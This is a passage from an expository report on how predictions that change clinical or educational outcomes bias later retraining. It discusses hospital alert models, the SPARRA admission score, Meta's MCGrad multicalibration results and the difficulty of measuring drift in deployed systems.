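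An assumption about neglect may explain part of the fall. Vaid and colleagues assumed that doctors would sometimes neglect patients whom the model rated safe, so they also changed 1% of its correct all-clears to deaths. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die, and that the model catches 90 of them and correctly clears 450 of the 900 survivors. Successful treatment would then change 4.5 records (5% of the correct warnings), and neglect would change just as many (1% of the correct all-clears). Deaths among patients who look safe are also especially hard to predict.

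One model can also distort the data for another. In a second simulation, 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data followed a kidney injury. Using a model to predict kidney injuries prevented 18 of those deaths and lowered the specificity of a later mortality model from 63% to 58%.

Both groups tried leaving affected patients out of retraining. Vaid and colleagues found that this did not fully restore performance. Colacci and colleagues removed every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, and suggest that this may help. However, removing these patients could ruin the model's calibration. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with alerts would deteriorate without extra treatment, and staff prevent three of these deteriorations. A model trained on all 100 would predict a risk of 27% instead of 30%. Removing the 73 who did not deteriorate would leave only the 27 who did, so the model would predict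 100%. It might still rank patients well, but a doctor could not use its probabilities.

Replacing a score that doctors already use causes a related problem. Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see version 3, and might act on it, when developers were preparing version 4. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) explains why such an update can be miscalibrated. Suppose a patient has a 40% risk of admission without help and 20% with it. The old score is 40%, so the doctor helps, and a new model trained on the resulting data predicts 20%. If the doctor sees only the new score and stops helping, the risk returns to 40%. The new model matches its training data perfectly, so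 even a multicalibration test on those data would not detect the problem.

### Multicalibration in production at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest known use of multicalibration. The algorithm, also called MCGrad, is part of hundreds of Meta's production models and makes over a million predictions a second.

Engineers at Meta often struggled to say which groups a model should be calibrated on. With the MCGrad algorithm, they list features, such as age and country, instead of defining groups, such as adults in the United States. MCGrad's boosted trees then find the miscalibrated groups. Since correcting one group can create errors in another, the algorithm runs further rounds until the loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

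MCGrad is also fast because it needs only a person's features. In a test with 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction. The correction algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues took about 5,000 and the tree method of Jin and colleagues about 1,300, because both check whether the person belongs to each group.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, with logistic regression as the only starting model. Across a large, automatically generated collection of groups, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with about 10% for isotonic regression. Hansen and colleagues had found isotonic regression much more competitive, but they tested at most 20 groups per dataset and used six kinds of starting model.

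The strongest production evidence comes from 27 models that Meta tested on live traffic. All already used Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve to a model's scores. MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of the 27, and Meta adopted it for those. In the four models with exact results available, the precision-recall score, which measures how well a model picks out positive cases, rose by between 1.4% and 33.4%. Squared loss, available for three of the four, fell by between 0.5% and 7.2%.

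These gains may not all come from better calibration. Platt scaling keeps cases in the same order, while MCGrad can reorder them because it uses the features again. Further ordinary boosting might have produced some of the same improvement, but the live tests did not compare MCGrad with it.

For another 120 models, Meta compared versions with and without MCGrad on stored test data. Expected calibration error fell for 86% of the models, and the median change was a 54% reduction. But the error rose by at least 8% in the worst-affected tenth of models, and by at least 26% in the worst-affected tenth in a later comparison of 65 models. The production comparisons do not include errors within groups.

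Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and traced most of them to mistakes in setting up the data, such as drawing training and test sets from different populations. Such a difference is normal in a feedback loop, and held-out data from the same period as the training data cannot reveal it in advance. Tax and colleagues also warn that MCGrad may make predictions worse after the data drift.

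### Obstacles to measuring drift in the field

None of these studies compared drift in a deployed system with and without multicalibration or consistent calibration. Meta's live tests came closest. They compared two versions of a model, but not how each changed over repeated retraining.

Besides running longer, a test that compares two versions of a model would need to give each version its own users and training data. If both retrain on the same pool of data, each learns from outcomes that the other influenced, and the difference between them shrinks. Some online services can keep the data separate, but this isn't possible for models trained on text from the public web, where everyone's outputs mix. Researchers would also need a comparison group whose outcomes no prediction had influenced. In a hospital, that would mean withholding warnings from some patients' doctors.

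The effects may also be too small to detect. If the high-risk label raised the graduation rate of the 11% of pupils who received it by 5 points, Wisconsin's overall rate would rise by only about half a point. Perdomo and colleagues report that graduation rates at schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles differ by roughly 5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points if the rates follow a bell curve. A trial that split 500 schools into two equal groups would then measure the difference between them to within about 0.6 points, so it could miss the label's entire effect. The difference between two ways of calibrating the scores would probably be smaller still. Adjusting for each school's earlier graduation rate would make the estimate more precise.

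Other changes happen at the same time. Fewer Wisconsin districts logged on at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Vaid and colleagues mention a sepsis model that a hospital withdrew because the pandemic had changed its data. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* considers cases where new standards of care or other prediction tools change treatment while a model is in use. When a patient recovers after an alert, the alert may have worked or may have been false, so a useful model can appear to get worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model can also do harm without losing accuracy.

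Repeated retraining is impractical to study in schools because outcomes arrive so late. Ten retraining cycles in Wisconsin, at five years each, would take half a century. An online service that learns within hours whether someone clicked a link could complete ten cycles in days. It could randomly assign users, or whole regions if users influence one another, to two separate retraining systems, only one of which used multicalibration. A small group whose experience did not depend on either model would provide outcomes for comparison. The service would also have to record how it acted on each prediction, which nobody did systematically in Wisconsin.
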